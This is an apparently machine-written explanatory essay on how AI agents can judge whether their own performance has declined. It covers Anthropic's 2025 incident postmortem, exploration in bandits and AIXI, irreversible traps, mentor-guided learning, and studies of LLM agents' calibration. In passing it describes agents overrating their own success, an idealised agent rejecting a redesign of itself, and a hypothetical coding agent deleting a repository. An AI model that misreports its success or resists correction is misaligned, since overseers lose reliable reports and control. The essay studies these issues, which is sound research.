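Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a decline in Claude language models that the company's own tests failed to reveal. The models hadn't redesigned themselves, and people did all the monitoring, but those people had to notice the decline and find its cause, as an agent monitoring itself would.

The first fault began on 5 August 2025, when some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 started going to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected about 0.8% of that model's requests until 29 August, when a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic made the problem worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests went to the wrong servers. A second fault, introduced on 25 August, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or obvious syntax errors into code. The third came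 from an update to the code that selects each token, which exposed an error in a compiler, the software that translates programs into machine instructions. This error sometimes made the system drop the most probable token.

Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety evaluations, has engineers make spot checks, and releases changes to a small group first. These checks missed the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a test that scores only the final result can miss them. Anthropic also admits it "relied too heavily on noisy evaluations", and it didn't run its quality evaluations continuously on the systems that served users.

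The first fault would have been hard to detect in its early weeks, even with a continuous test. Suppose the test tasks had gone through the same routing, the normal success rate was 70%, and every misrouted task failed. The success rate would have fallen only to 69.4%, and CUSUM with a threshold of 7 would have needed more than 90,000 tasks to detect the drop. When misrouting peaked at 16%, the success rate would have been 58.8%, and CUSUM would have needed about 250 tasks.

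The average also hid how unevenly the fault affected users. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, later requests in the same exchange were likely to go there too, so some users saw a marked decline while others saw none. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during the affected period had at least one message misrouted. An agent that tracks its success rate separately for each type of task or each server could detect a concentrated fault like this long before it showed in the overall average, although running more tests would also produce more false alarms.

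Users noticed the decline first, but their complaints in early August were hard to tell apart from the usual variation in feedback. Anthropic began investigating only in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. On 12 September, more than five weeks after the first fault began, Anthropic announced in *Model output quality* (2025), its public log of the incident, that it had identified the root causes.

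The causes were hard to find because the faults overlapped and produced different symptoms on different platforms. Anthropic had no clear way to connect complaints to its individual changes, and when complaints surged on 29 August, it didn't immediately suspect that day's traffic change. An agent that often modifies itself would have the same difficulty. If it needs 80 tasks to detect a decline and makes a new change every 20, it will have made about four changes by the time it detects one, and its record of results won't show which change was responsible.

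Rerunning a failed request didn't reliably reveal the compiler fault either. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the fault could appear or disappear depending on whether the engineers had switched on their debugging tools. They couldn't reproduce it on Sonnet 4 but reversed the update there as a precaution. A self-modifying agent that has kept its previous version can likewise restore it when it suspects, but can't prove, that a recent change caused the decline.

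## When poor performance leaves no evidence

An agent can perform badly forever without recording a surprising result. Suppose it has two options. A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5, B gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8, and the reward is otherwise 0. The agent tries each option once and from then on takes whichever has the higher average. With probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, A succeeds and B fails on these first tries. B's average is then 0, and A's average stays above 0 because it includes a success, so the agent never takes B again. It earns 0.3 less per round on average than it would by taking B, or about 300 less over 1,000 rounds.

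Meanwhile, the agent's estimate of A settles at 0.5, which is correct. CUSUM would not catch the mistake, because A's results keep agreeing with that estimate. The elimination test would not catch it either, because B has too few trials. The log is accurate but contains almost nothing about B. A coding agent could make the same mistake by trying a new search tool once, on a bug that no tool would have found, and never using it again.

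More trials at the start make this outcome rarer, but no fixed number rules it out. If the agent tries each option ten times, B's average will be below 0.5 in about 0.6% of cases.

### When an agent's own results can reveal the mistake

A greedy agent always takes the option that looks best on its current data. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) works out when such an agent can get stuck. The answer depends on a "decoy", an imaginary version of the problem in which a poor option gives the same reward as in reality but is the best one available. In the example, a decoy is a version where A's average reward is 0.5 and B's is 0.2. An agent that takes only A sees the same results in that version as in the real one.

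If the agent's background knowledge rules out every decoy, a greedy agent's average loss per round shrinks towards zero. If a decoy remains possible, the agent may keep choosing the poor option forever, although the probability of this can be very small. The main proof covers problems with a finite number of possible reward patterns.

Suppose the agent knows that the average rewards of A and B add up to 1.3. Once it has learned that A's average is 0.5, it can work out that B's is 0.8, even if its only trial of B failed. But few problems allow this kind of inference. Slivkins and colleagues find that greedy agents fail in almost all instances of several standard types of problem. They do better in some problems where the situation varies enough from round to round. A coding agent with varied tasks might therefore try many of its tools without meaning to explore, because different tools look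 best for different tasks.

### AIXI and the dogmatic prior

The greedy agent is careless because it treats one failure as if B never gave a reward. A more careful agent would keep some belief that B might be good, and weigh what it could gain from another trial against what it could lose. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, is an idealised agent of this kind. Its prior gives some weight to every environment that a computer program could describe, usually more if the program is short. AIXI updates these weights after every observation and takes the action with the highest expected future reward, counting distant rewards less than near ones.

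AIXI is a theoretical model of a perfectly rational learner that no computer could run. It has no separate rule for exploration. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), it explores when it expects the information to be useful and stops once it is sufficiently certain about its environment.

How much AIXI explores therefore depends on its prior. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, construct a "dogmatic prior" that can stop it from exploring at all. They start with an ordinary prior and call the weighted mixture of all its environments ξ. They then choose any policy π that a program could carry out, such as "always take option A", and define an environment ν. As long as the agent follows π, ν behaves exactly like ξ. As soon as the agent does anything else, ν pays 0 forever, which they call hell. The new mixture is

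ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

where ε is a small positive number. Every environment still has some weight, so ξ′ meets the formal requirements for AIXI's prior. The two weights don't add up to 1, but only their ratio matters here. With ε = 0.05, the agent starts out about 95% sure that departing from π leads to hell.

Leike and Hutter's Theorem 7 concerns an agent that has followed π so far. If the future reward that ξ predicts for π is above ε, on a scale from 0 to 1, then π's next action is the only optimal action under ξ′. To see why, compare the two choices. If the agent departs from π, it gets nothing if ν is true and at most 1 otherwise, so departing is worth at most

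ε/(1 + ε)

which is about 0.048 when ε = 0.05. If the agent keeps following π, ν and ξ predict the same rewards, so following π is worth whatever ξ predicts. For "always take A", that is about 0.5 once the agent has learned what A pays. The agent therefore keeps taking A, although B pays 0.8.

The agent never tests its belief in hell. Under Bayes' rule, an observation shifts weight between two hypotheses only if they give it different probabilities, and ν and ξ give the same probability to everything the agent can observe while it follows π. An agent that was 95% sure of hell at the start is still 95% sure after a million rounds. A single reward from B would refute ν, but the agent expects to lose almost everything by trying B.

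The theorem stops applying if the predicted reward for π falls to ε or below. The agent then loses little by abandoning π and may try something else. But ε can be arbitrarily small, so the theorem can apply even when π is very poor. In Leike and Hutter's example, the task is to predict a sequence of binary digits, and π gets only every third digit right. With a small enough ε, AIXI will stick to this policy and score 1/3, although random guessing would score 1/2.

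### Optimal by its own beliefs

The agent with the dogmatic prior gets 0.3 less reward per round than an agent that takes B, but by its own beliefs it isn't performing poorly. No other policy has a higher expected reward under ξ′, and the agent has made no calculation errors. AIXI's estimate of the value of the policy it follows converges to the true value, so the agent even learns what its own policy is worth.

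Both judgements are correct because they use different standards. The agent compares its policy with what it believes is attainable, while regret measures it against what is actually attainable. More thinking wouldn't remove this difference, since AIXI already has unlimited computing power. AIXI would also reject a redesign that would make it try B, for the same reason that it avoids B.

The agent also can't use a test across all computable environments to determine whether it is performing poorly. Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence averages an agent's rewards over those environments, weighted by a prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the measure uses AIXI's own prior, but a dogmatic AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum if the measure uses a different one. Another possible standard is Pareto optimality. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least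 as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy meets this standard, because for any policy, some environment rewards it and punishes its rivals.

An agent can also stop exploring too early without any threat of hell. This answers the obvious objection that nobody would give an agent a prior like the one above, which Leike and Hutter agree is unnatural, though they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural prior. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent with a safe action that always gives a reward of 0.5 and a risky one that gives 0 until some unknown round and 1 from then on. The agent assigns a 50% chance to the risky action never giving a reward and a 25% chance to it giving 1 from the start, and spreads the remaining 25% over later starting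 rounds. It values a reward in any round at 90% of the same reward one round earlier.

At the start, trying the risky action once is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for always playing safe, so the agent should explore. Suppose it tries the risky action in round 100 and gets no reward. The chance that this action will ever give a reward is then just under 1%. Another trial is worth at most 0.455, so the agent never tries again. If the risky action starts giving rewards in round 150, the agent loses 0.5 per round from then on, and everything it sees still fits its beliefs. Its decision was reasonable given what it knew, and if its prior is accurate, only about one in a hundred such agents will be unlucky in this way.

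A group of agents can have the same problem. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes equilibria in which each agent's policy is a best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about the other agents. If those beliefs are wrong about an action that no agent tries, the group may keep doing worse than it could.

### Thompson sampling

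An agent can escape this situation by sometimes acting on a possibility it considers unlikely. In Thompson sampling, the agent draws an environment at random according to its current beliefs, then follows the best policy for that environment for a while before drawing again. The selector in *Bayesian Online Model Selection* draws environments in the same way.

In the two-option example, suppose the agent starts by treating every success rate as equally likely. After the unlucky start, in which A succeeds and B fails, B still has the higher rate in one draw out of six. If the agent then takes A many times and learns that its success rate is 0.5, B has the higher rate in about one draw out of four. The agent will therefore soon try B again, and as B's successes accumulate, it will take B almost every time.

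Thompson sampling also works with the dogmatic prior. The prior gives the true environment some weight, and that weight never shrinks to zero because the environment keeps predicting the agent's observations well. Eventually, the agent will draw an environment in which B is better, take B, and find that hell doesn't follow. This may take a very long time if the prior gives such environments little weight.

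In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) prove that Thompson sampling works for any countable class of environments that includes the true one. Over time, the expected difference between the value of the agent's policy and that of the best policy shrinks to zero. The proof gives no rate, so it puts no limit on how long this takes. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) proves a stronger form of the guarantee for an agent that looks only a limited distance ahead and explores more often when it expects to learn more.

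Exploration can lose more reward than it gains. In an example from Leike and colleagues, with numbers added here, an agent chooses among 101 options. It knows that the first gives a reward of 0.999, one of the other 100 gives 1, and the rest give 0. If it always takes the first option, it loses a total of 0.1 over 100 rounds compared with always taking the best one. Thompson sampling tries about 50 other options on average before it finds the best one, so it loses about 50. An agent can be right to accept a small permanent loss, so a persistent shortfall doesn't by itself show that its design is bad.

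### Mistakes that can't be undone

The agent with 101 options loses only time by exploring, because a bad choice in one round has no effect on the next. Leike and colleagues need a similar condition to show that Thompson sampling's average regret per round falls to zero. They assume that an agent can behave badly for a long time, then switch to the best policy and still recover most of the value it would have had. Without this assumption, one mistake can cause a loss in every later round.

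Leike and colleagues' main guarantee doesn't need the assumption, but it means less without it. The guarantee compares the agent with the best policy available from its present position, however the agent got there. A coding agent that has deleted the only copy of a repository can meet this standard perfectly, because no policy could now do better. If it judged itself by this standard, it would find nothing wrong. Leike and colleagues accept that their guarantee gives an agent no reason to avoid such traps, and even requires it to explore them in case they contain something valuable.

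Cohen and colleagues prove that any agent that eventually acts optimally, from whatever situation it is in, in every computable environment will eventually destroy itself, unless it loses the ability to do anything that might destroy it, which they call incapacitation. For any course of action the agent has tried, some computable environment fits everything it has seen so far and would give it the maximum reward forever after one more attempt. The agent can't ignore this possibility, so it has to keep trying everything. If a dangerous action has a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent has about a 37% chance of surviving 100 attempts and about a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000. They also prove a slightly weaker version for agents that act optimally only on average over time.

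The theorem assumes that the real environment offers no way to get nearly the maximum reward forever. It also sets no time limit, so it gives no estimate of when disaster will strike. It doesn't apply to an agent that can rule out some environments in advance. As a child, one of the three researchers wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. An agent built to settle every such question would have to jump. The researcher never did, though it bothered him that he might be missing out on something enormous.

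A cautious agent and a dogmatic one can behave in the same way. Both avoid B because they expect disaster, and neither has any results from B. The dogmatic prior protects the agent if B does lead to disaster, but the agent loses 0.3 per round if B yields 0.8. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls the simplest version of this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell in advance which is which. No method of exploration can guarantee a good result, because the agent can only find out by taking one of the actions, and it can't undo that choice.

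A self-modifying agent can avoid some of these traps by making its trials reversible. It can test a redesign in an isolated copy and store the old version safely, so that it can go back to it if the redesign fails. This protection fails if the new version can delete the backup or do lasting damage outside the copy.

### Knowledge that can replace exploration

An agent that can't safely try an option needs to learn about it from somewhere else. Its designers can provide some of this knowledge, such as which actions are irreversible or how one option's value depends on another's, as in the example where the two averages add up to 1.3.

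Another agent's results can serve the same purpose. If another agent has taken B 100 times and recorded 80 successes, the first agent can learn roughly how often B succeeds, and that B isn't fatal, without taking it. This holds only if B would succeed as often for the first agent as it did for the other. A tool that works well for an agent with a strong language model may not help one with a weaker model.

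Even a perfect record of another agent's success wouldn't help the agent with the dogmatic prior. Its hell environment gives the same predictions as the ordinary mixture for everything the agent observes while following π, including reports about other agents. The agent could accept that others get 0.8 from B and remain 95% sure that B would ruin it. To learn that B wouldn't, it would have to let someone else choose an action for it.

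Cohen and colleagues propose an agent, Mentee, that does this. It never explores on its own initiative. When it expects to learn enough, it may let a mentor choose the action and watch what happens. Otherwise it takes the action it currently thinks best. They prove that the probability of handing over falls to zero and that Mentee's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's. The mentor doesn't have to be an expert, but it must be safe to follow. Mentee can still ruin itself when it chooses its own actions, because its beliefs may be wrong about situations the mentor never showed it.

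Mentee's test environment was a 10-by-10 grid with reward dispensers and traps that gave −30 on every step after an agent fell in. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 simulations, Mentee did better than the mentor and three agents that explored for themselves, including one that used Thompson sampling. Those three kept exploring until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor on only about 7% of its steps, but the environment was simple and the mentor already had the most important information.

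*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) shows that without further assumptions, any learning algorithm either asks its mentor for help constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. If the mentor's behaviour belongs to a class simple enough to learn, the agent can ask less and less often and still do well. Plaut and colleagues (2025) extend this result to an unlimited number of situations. Their agent asks for help when a situation is unlike any it has seen before, so it needs a reliable way to judge how similar two situations are. Otherwise it may mistake an unfamiliar situation for a familiar one and not ask for help.

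The mentor also limits what the agent can learn about its own performance. Plaut and colleagues define regret as the difference between the agent's reward and the mentor's. If the mentor always takes A, an agent that copies it has no regret, but earns 0.3 less per round than it would by taking B. Plaut and colleagues also cite a 2019 method by Kosoy that can outperform a poor mentor in a world with finitely many states. It requires the mentor to take only safe actions and to have some chance of taking the best one, so someone still has to try B.

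## Estimating success without an outside score

The methods described so far assume that an agent gets a score for its tasks, but a deployed coding agent often gets no feedback on whether its fix worked. It can still reread its work, run its own tests and estimate the chance that it succeeded, and it may have to judge its design from those estimates alone.

### Whether judging takes the same skill as doing

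Psychology offers one reason to doubt such estimates. In *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999), Justin Kruger and David Dunning argued that judging an answer often takes the same skill as producing it. Someone who doesn't know a grammar rule will break it and miss the mistake on rereading. Kruger and Dunning tested students on humour, grammar and logic, then asked them how they had done compared with the others. Students in the bottom quarter scored around the 12th percentile but placed themselves around the 62nd.

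Later critics, including Joachim Krueger and Ross Mueller in 2002, pointed out that statistics alone can produce much of this pattern. Suppose no student has any idea how the test went, and everyone guesses the 62nd percentile. The bottom quarter will overestimate by about 50 points on average, and the top quarter will underestimate by about 25. The weak students will seem much worse at judging their own performance than the strong ones, although all of them know equally little about how they did.

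A fairer question is whether weak performers are worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. In Kruger and Dunning's last experiment, students who had a short lesson in logic became better at picking out which of their earlier answers were wrong, so learning to do the task also helped them judge their answers.

The reply to the same-skill argument is that checking an answer is often easier than producing it. Finding the factors of a large number is hard, but anyone can multiply two numbers and compare the result. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured this advantage in language models. A model answers a question many times, scores its own answers and discards those with low scores. The generation–verification gap is then

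gap = accuracy of the answers it keeps − accuracy of all its answers

Suppose 60 of 100 answers are right, and the model keeps 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. It keeps 48 right answers and 16 wrong ones, so accuracy rises from 60% to 75%, a gap of 15 points. If it also kept 80% of the wrong answers, accuracy would stay at 60% and the gap would be zero. A model that keeps most answers can still have a positive gap, as long as it keeps a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones.

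Checking answers takes skill, though often less than producing them. Song and colleagues drew 128 answers per question on two sets of maths problems. The smallest models could solve some of the problems, but their gap was zero or negative with nearly every method of checking. Medium-sized and large models always had a positive gap if they wrote out their reasoning before giving a score. When one model checked another's answers, the gap grew with the checker's ability and shrank with the ability of the model that produced the answers. A strong model's answers leave less room for improvement, and its mistakes are likely to be subtler.

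Which argument holds depends on the task. Most of the models gained nothing from checking their own work on information retrieval, or on problems beyond their reasoning or planning ability. A model that misremembers the date of a treaty can only check the date against the same faulty memory. The same-skill argument fits these tasks, and probably judgements of grammar or style too. The advantage of checking is greatest when a mechanical test can show whether the answer is right, as with an equation, a puzzle with fixed rules or a program that must run without crashing.

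Software repair falls in between. A coding agent can run its program and see an error message without knowing how to fix the error. But judging whether the program does what the user wanted requires the same understanding of the request as writing the fix. If the agent misread the request, it will probably write tests that confirm its misreading.

### Early experiments on self-correction

In 2023 the evidence seemed to favour the same-skill argument. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to answer a question, review the answer and answer again. Without outside feedback, the models did worse after the review. On school maths problems, GPT-4 fell from 95.5% correct to 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two, and Llama-2 fell from 62.0% to 36.5% after two. GPT-3.5 lost little on maths, but on common-sense questions, where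 the wrong options often look plausible, it fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one review.

The results reversed when the researchers used the correct answers to stop the models from revising answers that were already right. GPT-3.5's accuracy on the maths problems then rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. It could correct about a third of its wrong answers but couldn't identify which answers were wrong.

This finding describes models that are now several generations old. *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) argued the opposite, and Song and colleagues found a positive gap in larger models. The tasks also differed, since Huang and colleagues' models had to decide whether to keep a single answer, while Song and colleagues' models rated a large batch. A model that judges a single answer badly may still rank a batch well enough to be useful.

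### Calibration and discrimination

Researchers measure the quality of an agent's estimates in two ways. An agent is well calibrated if its estimates match its results, so that it passes 70% of the tasks to which it gives a 70% chance. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) defines this as

Pr(Y = 1 | c = p) = p

for every level of confidence p that the agent uses. Here c is the confidence it states, and Y is 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. To calculate the expected calibration error, researchers sort tasks into groups by stated confidence, find the difference between average confidence and actual success in each group, and average these differences, giving more weight to larger groups.

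Discrimination is the ability to give higher estimates to successes than to failures. The usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

An agent can have either quality without the other. The agent described earlier that gave each of 100 tasks a 60% chance and passed 60 was perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC was 0.5. If it had given 95% to every task it passed and 90% to every task it failed, its AUROC would have been 1, but it would have been far too confident.

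Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, measured both qualities on 100 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-bench Pro. Three models attempted the tasks. For each model, a second agent running on the same model made separate estimates of the chance of success before the work, at three points during it, and after reading the finished fix. The second agent could read files but not change them, and it never saw the test results. In one version of the final review, the researchers told it to look for bugs before estimating.

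| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Calibration error after the work | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| Calibration error after looking for bugs | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.24 |

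After reading the fix, each model predicted more than twice as many successes as there were. Training may partly explain this overconfidence. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, training with human feedback worsened the calibration of GPT-4's answer probabilities, possibly because the reward models that score answers during this training tend to give confident ones higher scores.

The AUROC values for reviews done after the work are close to chance, but 100 tasks are too few to measure them precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.46 to 0.70 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.42 to 0.67 for Claude Opus 4.5, so these reviews could be worthless or moderately useful.

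All three models had a slightly higher AUROC before the work than after it, even though they had less information then. None of these differences is statistically significant on its own. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking fix raises the reviewer's confidence. On a task involving a web browser's dark mode, the agent first estimated a 45% chance of success because the fix needed an exact setting name that it couldn't look up. After reading a sensible-looking fix, it estimated 82%, but the fix failed.

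Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) used a larger sample in the first of three experiments in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*. They asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks before attempting it, with hidden reasoning switched off so that models couldn't solve a task before giving an estimate. Every model was overconfident, but most had an AUROC above chance. Newer and larger models generally didn't have a higher AUROC, except in the Claude family, where both calibration and discrimination seemed to improve with capability.

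### Estimates during the work

An agent's estimates don't necessarily improve as it works, even though it learns more about the task. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% three quarters of the way through, below its actual success rate of 27%. The average alone doesn't show that Claude also became worse at telling successes from failures. Its AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.52 because it had lowered its estimates for both almost equally. GPT-5.2-Codex also became less confident without getting better at telling successes from failures. Gemini's AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64, though its average estimate was still three times its success rate near the end.

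Barkan and colleagues' third experiment used 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an easier benchmark. The model working on each task estimated its chance of success after every command, up to 70 commands per task. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went on. Their AUROC rose at first because they quickly gained confidence in the tasks they would pass, then fell as they slowly gained confidence in the tasks they would fail. Only four of the ten models distinguished passes from failures significantly better at the end than after the first command, and models with hidden reasoning did no better than the others.

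Claude's confidence therefore fell in one study and rose in the other. Kaddour and colleagues used a separate observer, while Barkan and colleagues asked the model doing the work, which may have been biased toward its own approach. The models and tasks also differed, so the comparison can't show whether this caused the difference. A later study, *Last Step Matters* (2026), found the same overconfidence on long tasks. Halfway through, the average estimated chance of success was 77%, but the actual success rate was 31%.

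### Asking for bugs

All three models that Kaddour and colleagues tested were better calibrated when they looked for bugs. In one task, a one-line fix to fetch a missing identifier from a library catalogue's database failed. An ordinary reviewer had given it an 85% chance of success, but the bug-seeking reviewer gave it 25% because it found that a later step would still leave the identifier out of the output.

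Lowering every estimate can be enough to improve calibration. To check for this, the researchers compared how far the estimates fell on successes and on failures. For GPT-5.2-Codex they fell by 0.11 on successes and 0.12 on failures, so the bug-seeking review lowered the estimates without better separating successes from failures. Claude's fell by 0.08 on successes and 0.16 on failures, and Gemini's by 0.05 and 0.18. These two models may have found real faults, although neither difference was statistically significant. The bug-seeking review also cost about twice as much, $0.52 per task instead of $0.23.

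Agreement between models is an unreliable substitute for an outside score. Before the work began, all three models made the same pass-or-fail prediction on 87% of tasks, and only 13% of these shared predictions were correct. When the reviewers looked for bugs, they agreed on 44% of tasks, and 38% of their shared predictions were correct. Overconfident models can easily agree with one another, so an agent gains little from a second opinion that shares its bias.

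### What a record of results can repair

An agent that sometimes learns its real results can use them to correct its estimates. A common method, Platt scaling, fits a curve that converts each original estimate s into a corrected probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(as + b))

The numbers a and b are the values that best fit the known results. Fitting them reduced GPT-5.2-Codex's calibration error after the work from 0.42 to 0.01, while looking for bugs reduced it only to 0.30. Kaddour and colleagues don't mention fitting the curve on separate tasks, so 0.01 may be optimistic.

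The correction doesn't change discrimination. If a is positive, the tasks keep the same order when ranked by estimate, so the AUROC stays at 0.58. Since the original estimates barely separate successes from failures, the corrected ones mostly lie close to the average success rate of 35%. The agent now knows that it fails about 65 tasks in 100, but it still can't tell which ones.

This matters if the agent uses a low estimate as the trigger for treating a task as a failure. Across all models and methods, 62% of Kaddour and colleagues' estimates for failed tasks were 0.7 or higher. Suppose an agent fails 72 of 100 tasks, which is the average for the three models, and counts a task as failed only if its estimate is below 0.7. It misses

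0.62 × 72 ≈ 45

failures and catches 27. If its AUROC is near chance, it will also flag a similar share of its successes, or about 11 of 28. It will then count 38 failures and conclude that it solved 62 tasks, when it solved 28. If its standard is 60%, it will see no reason for a redesign.

Looking for bugs would help somewhat. When the reviewer looked for bugs, 45% of estimates for failed tasks were 0.7 or higher, compared with 72% under an ordinary review. In the example, this would reduce missed failures from about 52 to 32.

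Platt scaling can't fix the trigger. Nearly every estimate is close to 0.35, so a threshold of 0.7 flags almost every task and a threshold of 0.2 flags almost none. Scaling does correct the agent's overall estimate of its success rate. An average of 35% is clearly below a standard of 60%, and that may be enough for the agent to consider a redesign. But the agent could have calculated the 35% directly from its record of results.

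Corrected estimates can also become outdated without any sign. Suppose an agent's estimates average 0.75 on tasks it passes and 0.72 on tasks it fails. If its success rate falls from 35% to 15%, its overall average falls only from about 0.731 to about 0.725. A correction fitted to the old results would still give a success rate close to 35%. An agent whose estimates barely distinguish successes from failures therefore can't detect a decline from those estimates, and needs fresh results from outside.

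A record of results is more valuable to an agent that can already tell its successes from its failures fairly well. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), three methods of asking agents for their confidence all gave estimates that were too high but still useful for ranking. An agent with estimates like these only needs to learn where to put the threshold, which it can do from a fairly short record.

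### Learning to decline work

Barkan and colleagues' second experiment tested whether models could learn from their failures without retraining. They offered each model a series of nine contracts, each for one Python task. The model earned $1 for correct code and lost $1 for incorrect code, and it could decline any contract. It saw the results of the contracts it had accepted and was instructed to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence. Every tested model had solved half of the tasks, and none had solved the other half. Each model completed 512 such series.

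A model that accepted every contract, or declined every one, would break even on average. A perfect judge would accept half of the contracts and earn an average of $0.50 per offer. Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted most contracts at first, but by the fifth it was accepting about half, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and kept earning about nothing. Other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also improved greatly, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models.

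The successful models hadn't become much better at recognising which tasks they could do. Sonnet 3.5's AUROC didn't improve, and the other successful models' rose only slightly. They profited mainly because they declined more often. If a model accepts a share h of the tasks it can do and a share f of those it can't, its average profit per offer is

0.5h − 0.5f

Accepting every contract earns zero, and so does declining half at random, because h and f are then both 0.5. But a model that accepts 70% of the tasks it can do (h = 0.7) and 30% of those it can't (f = 0.3) earns $0.20 per offer. The record of failures made these models more selective, which raised their earnings because they could already partly distinguish the tasks they could do from those they couldn't. A model with an AUROC of 0.5 would have gained nothing from being more selective.

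Even the models that learned to decline contracts predicted that they would pass more than half of the tasks. Their stated estimates fell only a little, but the models were risk-averse, so this led them to decline many more contracts. Each model's decisions were largely consistent with accepting a contract only when its own estimate of success was above a threshold. Barkan and colleagues concluded that the models' choices were roughly rational given their overoptimistic estimates.

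Decisions don't always follow stated estimates so closely. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) gave agents fabricated evidence about unpredictable events. The agents' stated probabilities moved by 3 points, but their decisions to commit to a prediction moved by 48. An agent that monitored only its stated confidence would have missed this change in its behaviour.

### Training an agent to predict its failures

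Results can also improve discrimination if they change the model itself. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small language model to give its chance of success at every step of a task. Part of its reward at each step was

1 − (c − Y)²

where c is the stated confidence and Y is the final result, 1 or 0. This reward favours honest estimates. If the true chance of success is 0.3, stating 0.3 earns 0.79 on average, while stating 0.9 earns only 0.43.

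On recorded attempts at household tasks, text games and online shopping, AUROC rose after training from 0.52, 0.58 and 0.46 to 0.68, 0.72 and 0.85. Some of this reflects how far the agent had got. A simple predictor using only the step number and output length did about as well or better on the household tasks and text games. When Hathidara removed the influence of those two factors, the trained model's AUROC was still 0.63, 0.68 and 0.81, while the untrained model's was close to chance.

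Hathidara then trained the model while it attempted household tasks several times each. From its first step, the trained agent could recognise which tasks it was likely to fail, but it was much worse at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. This self-knowledge could help an agent decide which weaknesses a redesign should address. It would be less useful for choosing which of several fixes to submit.

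### Small and newer models

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared two small models, Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B, with a much larger one, GLM-5.2, on tasks done by typing commands in a terminal. Before starting, each model estimated its chance of success from the task description alone. On the easier of two benchmarks, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, Tmax-9B by 22 and Qwen3.5-9B by 38. On the harder one, Terminal-Bench 2.1, the overestimates were 15, 24 and 41 points, respectively.

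The statistical criticism of Kruger and Dunning also applies to these differences, which otherwise seem to support their claim. Adding the overestimates to the actual success rates on the easier benchmark gives predictions of about 86% for GLM-5.2, 77% for Tmax-9B and 80% for Qwen3.5-9B. These predictions are fairly similar, and the small models are more overconfident largely because they succeed less often. On one task, for example, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

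A second test gives better evidence about skill because it doesn't depend on how confident each model is. Suvarna and colleagues collected 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B at each task and asked all three models to score them from the logs of commands and outputs. They then checked how often the attempt with the highest score had succeeded.

| Who chose the attempt | Success, easier benchmark | Success, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Share of possible gain, easier benchmark | Share of possible gain, Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
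| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect choice | 85.0% | 56.2% | 100% | 100% |
| GLM-5.2 | 64.6% | 44.0% | 53% | 65% |
| Tmax-9B | 55.4% | 37.2% | 31% | 45% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.2% | 35.8% | 28% | 41% |
| Random choice | 42.0% | 21.6% | 0% | 0% |

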